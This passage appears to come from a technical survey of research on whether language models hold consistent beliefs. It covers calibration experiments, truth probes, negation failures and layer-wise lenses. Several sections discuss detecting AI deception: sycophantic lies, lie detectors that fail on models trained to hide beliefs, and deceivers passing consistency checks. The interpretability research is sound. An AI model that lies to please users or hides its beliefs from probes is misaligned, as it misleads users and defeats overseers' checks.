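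The bets agreed with one another and disagreed with the stated probabilities, as we would expect if a different fragment guided each task. But the published betting prompt suggests another explanation. It included an instruction to form a new estimate and one worked example, a bet on "Yes", which may have biased the bets towards "Yes". The coin-toss prompt had an example for each side. The experiment is good evidence that the stated probabilities poorly predicted how these models would bet, and weaker evidence that the models had two stable views of each event.

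In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its uncertain ones. Whether Llama 3.1 8B seemed to do this on a set of short factual questions depended on how they measured confidence. The correlation between confidence and keeping the answer was 0.64 when they sampled 100 answers and counted how many agreed, but −0.89 when they used next-token probabilities.

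The researchers also tested how models update on new information. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the probability calculated from the model's own estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The typical gap was about 0.24 for Llama, the most consistent model, and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

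*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) is more favourable to large models, reporting a correlation of 0.906 between agreement with Bayes' rule and the logarithm of a model's size. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated roughly correctly at the start of repeated games but less accurately as play went on. Poor updating is different from fragmentation, since a model could have a single view and revise it badly.

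### Whether the stated probability is behind the decision

Pal and colleagues had to tell the models what to value to work out the right bet. Yamin and colleagues found two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief behind a decision, whatever the model values. First, the probability should reflect all the information the model uses to judge the outcome. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for every patient in two groups, but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the disease is in fact more common in that group, the model was using information that it left out of the stated probability. Second, a higher stated probability should move the model's choices towards the actions that are better if the patient is ill.

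In all 16 combinations of four model set-ups and four diagnostic tasks, the decision contained some information about the patient's real condition that was missing from the stated probability, though often only a little. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict the patient's condition reduced the error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to do so in one.

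Meeting both conditions would show only that the model behaves like some reasonable decision-maker who believes the stated number. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could also meet them. A model's stated probabilities can also guide its decisions without obeying the rules of probability. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) had found that models' stated probabilities often break those rules in ways that resemble human errors. Yamin and colleagues saw similar violations, and the models that did best on decisions were not necessarily the best at following the rules.

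### Related facts and social pressure

A model might also give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They asked the questions again after showing the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents gave that answer.

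Xu and colleagues suggest that a fact is more secure when the model also knows related facts. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and combined the results into a score:

score = *p*(target) × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p*(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are how often it answers each of the *m* related questions correctly. If the model always answers the main question correctly, and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time, the score is about 0.71.

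The score predicted resistance to pressure. Among facts that Qwen3 had always answered correctly, accuracy under pressure from other agents was 82.4% for the top 35% by score and 70.8% for the bottom 35%. The other three models showed similar gaps. However, the low-scoring facts were also more obscure and difficult, so the score may partly measure how well known a fact is. How far accuracy falls also depends heavily on the set-up. In the later tests, Qwen3 remained about 62% accurate on the low-scoring facts and 81% on the high-scoring ones even when the other agents were unanimous, far above the original 33.8%.

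The fall to 33.8% shows that a model can give 30 identical answers about a fact without holding it securely, but it does not show that the model has a second view of it. The model may have treated the other agents' answers as evidence, or gone along with them without believing them. To find a fragment, we would also ask the related questions after showing the model the false consensus, and check whether it answers them as if Palis had held the post.

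### One number behind sixteen answers

All these experiments compare one kind of answer with another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead ask whether a single hidden number can explain many answers at once. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** whether a patient from a US health survey has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** whether a certain player in this game of hidden roles is a werewolf, judging from the transcript so far.
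- **Social science:** which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

For every case, each of nine models answered sixteen prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked for a judgement on a five-step scale, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". Thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve asked for the three matching decisions described above at each of four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%).

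Smolin and Wilder then assume that behind all sixteen answers there is one number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief in that case. They link it to each yes-or-no decision with the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*), where logit(*z*) = ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

On the left, *a* = 1 means the model takes the action, for example by recommending screening. On the right, each prompt has its own constants *a* and *b*, which are the same for every case. The constant *a* sets how readily the model acts, and *b* sets how sharply its choice depends on *z*. Suppose a screening prompt has *a* = 2.2 and *b* = 2. The model then recommends screening 10% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.25 and 90% of the time when *z* is 0.5. The stated probabilities are assumed to scatter around *z*, which fixes the scale of *z*.

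They require *b* to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without some such restriction, a good fit would show little because, as Wilder writes in a blog post, any behaviour will fit if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on most of the cases and held out 20%. For each held-out case, they worked out *z* from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, a version of AUROC that also works for answers with more than two levels.

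The most capable models had concordances of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and *z* explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Scores broadly followed general capability, with weaker models scoring much lower. For the best models, *z* also predicted decisions in a wording or domain not used to estimate the constants. Their numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

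The formula also shows how a model can give inconsistent answers from a single estimate. A prompt's real threshold is the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time. In weaker models, this threshold often differed from the one in the instructions, and it was often higher for bets than for equivalent decisions. Such a model could state a probability of 0.25, follow the 20% screening rule and still decline the matching bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

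If a model used one view to state probabilities and another to bet, its bets would be predictable from its other bets but much less so from its stated probabilities. Two hidden numbers per case should then predict its answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder compared the two approaches for all 27 combinations of model and domain, predicting each answer from the other fifteen. Adding the second number did not detectably improve the predictions.

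This is the most direct behavioural test so far of whether a language model's view is unified or fragmented. Two answers could disagree because of noise, a shifted threshold or a second view. The statistical model represents each of these separately, so we can test whether a second view is needed to explain the answers. It was not needed even for the weaker language models, whose answers look more like noisy uses of one estimate than like uses of two organised ones.

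The test could miss several kinds of fragmentation. Every prompt described the case in full and named the claim, so the model was judging evidence it had been given. The test would not detect a fact from training that the model could use in only one direction or one language. The prompts also asked the model to reason before answering, which may make its answers more uniform than quick ones would be, and none involved a long conversation or an adopted character. Two separate estimates that ranked the cases in the same way would look like one, and a conflict over a handful of cases would barely affect the averages.

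### How reasoning changes the estimate

In the same post, Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the base model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with a whole conversation in its context. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without asking them for a number. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, then five probabilities from the end of each piece.

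Typically, about half of the variation among the 25 probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. The same model could therefore give different estimates from the same evidence, depending on how it happened to reason.

They then sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each one with all sixteen prompts. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped predict answers that followed another, so the instances had much in common. But predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. The reasoning had changed an estimate that later judgements and decisions both used.

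If a model gives different probabilities for the same claim in two conversations, the difference may come only from how its reasoning went in each. To show that a role-play or a change of language is responsible, researchers need to sample the model's reasoning several times in each setting and find that the probabilities differ more between the settings than within them.

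## Reading truth from activations and checking whether there is one signal

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's hidden degree of belief from its answers. Other researchers instead train probes to classify claims as true or false from the model's activations. If all the probes that work on a claim agree, the model may have a single truth signal. If they disagree, the model may have conflicting representations, or one of the probes may be measuring something other than truth.

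### Training a probe

To fit the probe *p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)), the researcher labels each statement *y* = 1 if it is true and *y* = 0 if it is false. Training adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the average of

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The loss is 0.11 for a true statement with *p* = 0.9 and 2.30 for one with *p* = 0.1. Each training step adds a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)(*h* − μ) to *w*, so a true statement with a low *p* moves *w* towards its activation, and a false statement with a high *p* moves *w* away from its activation.

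The labels are the only source of information about truth in this procedure, so any other property that matches them on the training statements will reduce the loss just as well. One such property is how probable the model finds the text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between this probability and truth in Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" but −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A probe trained only on sentences without negation might therefore be measuring probability.

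As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where they differ. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better overall, so they detected more than probability.

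The result also depends on what right answers are compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction that would pick out the right answer to multiple-choice questions. When they compared right answers with no answer, the direction mainly tracked whether an answer was present. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy on four-option science questions was 27.6%, barely above chance. Comparing right answers with wrong ones raised accuracy to 66.5%.

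The researcher also has to choose where in the text to take the activation. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a prompt containing "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into one that said "Chicago" instead, one position at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the sentence, including the full stop, shifted the answer towards "TRUE". They used the full stop for their probes because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, for example with all statements ending in "China" together.

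Middle layers usually work best for reading truth from activations. Armstrong and colleagues found that the best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through each of their five models, though other studies have used earlier layers. Researchers should choose the layer on separate data, because trying every layer on the test set will make the result look better than it is.

Marks and Tegmark also fitted the direction without logistic regression, using the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, as Laubrock did for steering. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But with directions learned from the city sentences, adding the difference of averages to LLaMA-2-13B's activations moved its response to false Spanish statements 77% of the way to its usual response to true ones, while adding the logistic direction moved it only 13%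 of the way. Logistic regression can tilt its direction to cancel out an overlapping feature, which helps separate the statements but may move the direction away from the one that affects the answer.

### Early probes and the problem of negation

An influential early method used no truth labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave models each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves, and then trained a probe to minimise

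(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are its scores for the two versions. The first term is small when the scores add up to 1. The second rules out the lazy solution of giving everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, for example, while two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

This method, called contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. The training does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe reading its activations did not fall.

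*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 statements labelled true or false, covering six topics such as animals and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the model's activations for statements from five topics, then tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. For Meta's OPT-6.7B, average accuracy was 71% at the best layer, compared with about 54% when they showed the model a few examples and asked it directly. Because the test topic was always new, the classifier could not succeed just by memorising facts about the training topics.

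Classifiers trained to read truth from activations did better on new topics than on negated statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six classifiers trained on plain statements did worse than chance on at least one of the negated sets. The classifiers still did poorly when the training data included some negated statements.

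Contrast-consistent search also failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. The probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were only 50–57% accurate, and some had learned to tell which statement in each pair contained the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency cannot single out truth, because other properties satisfy the same rule. For example, the probabilities that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that after the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

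Marks and Tegmark had more success with simple, unambiguous statements. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four," classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. The two sets of statements have little in common apart from truth, so this is good evidence of a shared encoding. Training on plain and negated statements together also improved results on other negated statements.

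In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest how such an encoding can arise. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so a network can predict the next statement better if it registers whether the text so far is true. They trained a small network on text of this kind, and it first memorised individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones.

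Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the negation failures with two directions. One separates true from false in all statements. The other also separates them, but it reverses for negated statements. This invented example gives the first direction a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 2:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses | Score from a probe trained on plain statements |
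|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

A probe trained on the first two rows learns the direction (1, 2), along which the plain statements differ most. Its score is the first number plus twice the second, so it misclassifies both negated statements. A probe that used only the general direction would classify all four statements correctly. If the second strength were 0.5 instead of 2, the probe trained on plain statements would also classify all four correctly. If the general direction becomes relatively stronger with depth, this effect would explain the inverted scores that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers and the recovery in later ones.

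In the table, the direction that reverses is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, whether or not the sentence is true. It could therefore encode an association between the two names, as Marks and Tegmark suggest for a similar feature. The failure on negated statements doesn't imply that the model believes Paris is in Japan.

Bürger and colleagues used both directions to classify model replies in 52 lying scenarios with 93.8% accuracy. Other work suggests that two dimensions may be too few. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) reports families of directions that affected how models handled true and false statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines whether the number of dimensions depends on what the model knows.

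### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2025 there was good evidence that truth probes transfer between subjects and good evidence that they do not. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both can be right. They propose that models have truth directions of varying generality, some of which work for nearly every kind of statement, some for several kinds and some for only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of truth:

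- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is generally recognised as right.

Each of the first four sets had about 1,200 statements, half true and half false, and the ethical set had 4,000. The false statements were made through changes such as negations, altered numbers and substituted facts. For most of the sets, Ying and colleagues presented each statement as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact. They averaged the layer 33 activations over the whole reply and fitted logistic probes.

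They also built two sets of unusual lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they first recorded the model's own answers to science and mathematics questions. They then asked each question again with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to agree. In the matching honest cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model switched only 8.5% of the time.

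For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues then counted false statements as honest, because the user expected them, and true statements as lies.

Probes for any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. One probe trained on all the sets together worked well on every set, about as well as the best separate probes. So the activations contain a direction that covers sycophantic lies, but training on ordinary facts fails to find it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had similarly found, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks.

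The two scores of 0.55 mean different things. On the sycophantic set, the probe could barely distinguish answers that matched the model's earlier view from answers that did not. On the expectation-inverted set, true statements count as lies, so a probe that responded only to literal truth should score close to 0, and one that responded only to what the user expected should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither, and might come from a probe that responds to both.

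### When two directions amount to the same signal

One way to compare two probes is to measure the angle between their weights. Armstrong and colleagues did this for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, and none had a cosine above about 0.31. They concluded that models encode several independent kinds of correctness.

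Ying and colleagues show that the ordinary angle can mislead. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 200 of them. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores. They therefore used the *Mahalanobis cosine*, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary:

cos(*w*_A, *w*_B) = (*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B) / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) · √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

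Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test-set activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the test statements.

Suppose the activations have two independent dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look almost opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because their scores mostly rise and fall together.

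Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other (*R*² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. For example, the definitional and empirical probes were nearly at right angles by the ordinary cosine, yet the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The close fit is partly expected, because if one probe is almost perfect on a dataset, another probe will do well there to the extent that its scores agree with the first.

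The near-right angles in Armstrong's study are therefore weak evidence of separate encodings, but the study's transfer results are better evidence. In three small models, a direction fitted to science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5–13 percentage points, while one fitted to TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38–45. These results don't show what the TruthfulQA direction encodes. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as separating measured answers from overconfident ones, which may be partly a difference in tone.

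### Removing the shared directions

A single probe can work in every domain even if the model has several truth signals rather than one general signal. Suppose a model marks truth in fiction along one axis and truth in logic along another, at right angles to the first. A probe that points halfway between the two axes will classify both kinds of statement.

To find out what else was there, Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed directions from the activations. For a direction *v* of length 1, the operation is

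new *h* = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*,

which leaves no difference between statements along *v*. They trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and continued. The first five directions they found this way worked on every set. Accuracy for the first one ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a set of replies about insider trading.

They then removed directions that worked on several sets and trained probes on each set separately. The new probes were accurate on their own sets and mostly close to chance on the others. Truth was therefore still readable for individual domains after the shared directions were removed.

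In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for that kind then did no better than chance, while probes for the other kinds still worked on their own datasets. Transfer between the remaining kinds failed for some pairs but not for others. Where it failed, it had apparently depended on directions shared with the erased kind. They also fitted a model of overlapping directions to all these results, and it assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six kinds of truth.

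The directions ranked differently when used for steering. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues added truth directions while the model processed correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions increased the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by 0.05, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and 7%. The test also favoured the domain-specific directions, because most of them came from factual sets, while the general one also had to cover sycophancy.

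Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can detect but the model does not use. Marks and Tegmark's much larger effects are compatible with this suggestion. They changed the activations of a statement that the model then had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE", and this task is closer to the one their probes had learned.

Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on every kind of truth except ethical and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the post-trained versions. The Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly, so the result may depend on how one fits the probe. This change might help explain why post-trained models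 flatter users more, but the researchers did not test whether altering the representations alters the flattery.

### Coexisting encodings and conflicting ones

A model can encode truth in several ways without any conflict. If a direction works for fiction but is at chance on logic, its outputs on logical statements are uninformative. Two probes conflict only when they classify the same claim in opposite ways and both work on claims of that kind.

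Some disagreement between probes is just error. If two probes are each 95% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 9.5% of claims. To suggest a conflict in the model, disagreement should be more frequent than this or concentrated on claims that have something in common, and it should recur when researchers retrain the probes on different statements.

Two probes can seem to show that a model holds conflicting beliefs when one of them measures how likely a statement is to appear in text. That probe may give "Humans use only 10% of their brains" a high score because people often write it, while a probe that tracks truth better gives it a low one. A test set with unlikely truths and familiar falsehoods should expose the difference.

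Expected behaviour is harder to separate from truth. When an assistant answers ordinary questions, the true reply is usually also the one the user wants, so a probe may learn to detect either one. Instructing the model to lie separates the two, and training can too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Activation probes had worked on models prompted to lie, and improved with capability across 31 models. Their performance dropped sharply on the trained models. On the prompted models, the probes may have been responding partly to the prompts that induced the lies.

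Polarity could explain the reading of 0.15 at layer 8 in the invented record, since the claim contains "cannot". One can check this by giving the same probe the opposite claim, "Sound can travel through a vacuum". If that also gets a low score, say 0.10, the probe scores both a claim and its negation as false.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses a *contradiction index* for such cases, which adds the product of the two "yes" scores to the product of the two "no" scores. If each "no" score is 1 minus the "yes" score, the index here is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78. Two scores of 0.5 would give 0.5, and a clear preference for either claim would give a lower number. A high index shows that the scores are inconsistent, but the inconsistency may come from the probe. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced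 "not" with a meaningless string to check that a probe was responding to the negation and not just to an extra word.

If the opposite claim instead got 0.85, the two scores would be consistent with each other but wrong about the physics. A probe that gave low scores to every sentence containing "cannot" would produce the same pair, so the researcher should also test other true sentences with "cannot". If those get high scores, the researcher has much better reason to think that layer 8 encodes this claim as false.

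## Comparing readings across layers and reasoning steps

In the invented record, the probe at layer 8 gives "Sound cannot travel through a vacuum" a score of 0.15, and the probe at layer 24 gives it 0.92. If both probes have passed the checks for negation, we could say that the model holds two conflicting verdicts on the claim, or that its computation is unfinished at layer 8, since a network works out its answer in stages. To decide between these descriptions, we need readings from every layer and an idea of what a reading at each depth can show.

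### A probe at every layer

The same information can lie along different directions at different depths, so researchers usually train a new probe for each layer. Poulis and colleagues did this for nine tasks in four small models: the 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3 and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Each task had between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. These are the results for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B:

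| Task | Example or description | When truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| Negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Two city statements joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, 2 cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
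| Counting, 5 cities | The same kind of statement with a longer list | Late; AUROC about 0.8 |
| Double counting | Two countries and six cities | Late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late; AUROC about 0.65 at layer 12, high by layer 25 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late, and less clearly |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late, and least clearly |

The model can verify the two-city statement without counting, by checking whether both cities are in France. This shortcut fails with three cities, and the AUROC dropped at that length. Adding a fourth and a fifth city made little further difference, so the difficulty seems to come from counting. A probe trained on the two-city lists scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists.

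A probe gives a score even when the model has not yet computed whether a statement is true. At an early layer, a score of 0.3 for "37 + 15 = 52" might seem to show that the model treats the sum as false, even though no probe can reliably separate true sums from false ones at that layer. Conversely, a low AUROC in Poulis and colleagues' results does not show that the information is missing, because they looked only for linear patterns at the final token. They also did not compare the probes with the models' own answers.

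Their results help explain why probes trained on plain city statements score an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, then recover. The researchers measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of the two directions proposed by Bürger and colleagues. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of this variation and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their two-dimensional account may describe the middle of a transition. We would expect this shift if the network first links Paris with France and only later processes "not", but shares of variation cannot show that the later pattern is computed from the earlier one.

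Probe results depend on the prompt as well as the layer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between the instruction "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the three simplest factual tasks, the probes from the two prompts were almost at right angles. Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary angles can be misleading, but the probes trained on bare statements also did much worse on the instructed versions at some layers. The instruction improved some kinds of transfer. For example, probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to the simple city tasks without it, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared in other pairs of tasks.

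Several controls narrow down the cause. Prefixes of the same length, such as "Green table running bright.", changed the directions less and did not improve transfer in the same way. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave directions close to those for bare statements. The effect therefore seems to depend on both a request for a judgement and a cue to give it. Comparisons between a probe and a model's answer should use activations from the prompt that produced the answer.

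### Reading the layers with a lens

A researcher can use a lens to track a claim across layers by asking the model whether the claim is true or false, then comparing the scores of "True" and "False" at the last position of the prompt at each layer. This shows which word scores higher, which may differ from any encoding of the claim's truth.

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, which is a fair approximation near the end of the network, but earlier layers may store information along other directions. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) prefers it to the logit lens as more faithful in early layers. However, a readout that matches the final output may hide the steps that led there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a prompt on which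 Claude reached "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, displacing "Mars". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from a term that was the same for every input.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses the average effect of the remaining layers instead. A *Jacobian* is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. With *h* for the activation at some layer and *W* for the unembedding matrix, the lens is

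*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

readout = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)),

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before unembedding.

Suppose that activations have two entries, and in the final layer the first favours "True" and the second favours "False". The logit lens translates an activation of (3, 0) at layer 10 as "True". But if raising the first entry at layer 10 usually raises the second entry in the final layer, and raising the second usually raises the first, *J* turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) and the Jacobian lens gives "False".

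This lens also has a limited range. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Earlier readouts are noisy, and later ones mostly show the next token. Anthropic's researchers do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. The R-Lens, a variant meant to help with early layers, did not improve readings there in the experiments reported in *U-Space* (2026). In a 32-layer model with the same proportions, the useful range would be roughly layers 12 to 29, so the lens could be used to check the reading at layer 24 but not the one at layer 8.

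The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it does not show how those concepts are related. If "sound", "vacuum" and "travel" all appear in a readout, we still do not know whether the model treats the claim as true. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, warns of missed concepts and false positives. A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect hints that Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed. It scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts. The gap was too small to pass the test the commenter had set in advance.

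### Correct answers that later layers reverse

Some models seem closer to the right answer in their middle layers than in their final ones. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models classification tasks preceded by worked examples. In one condition, the examples were systematically mislabelled. Every vegetable might be labelled "sport", for example. They used the logit lens to find the most probable answer at each layer.

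In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar after correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13 or 14. It then rose after correct examples and fell after incorrect ones. Switching off every layer after the 16th raised accuracy after incorrect examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it only from 65.5% to 64.0% after correct ones. The same kind of intervention raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, so GPT-J is an unusually clear case. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the fall in accuracy after incorrect examples to late attention heads that copy the false labels.

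They conjectured that a model in this situation represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. But a model that has learned the relabelling rule also has to classify a beet as a vegetable before it can label it a sport, so the right answer may be an intermediate step. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports this second explanation. It studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples follow a rule such as 2 + 2 = 5, and found that models handled the task in two steps, with the second using the result of the first. This cannot fully explain the earlier results, because late layers also reduced accuracy when the labels were random and there was no rule to apply.

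Later work has found the pattern in some settings and not in others. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports it on all tasks tested. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a wrong hint from a supposed board-certified physician overtook the correct answer at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, while hints from less authoritative people did not. Halawi and colleagues had found no effect of size in models of up to 20 billion parameters. But *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested three models under pressure from a user and found that the excess signal in the middle layers shrank with size, from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B.

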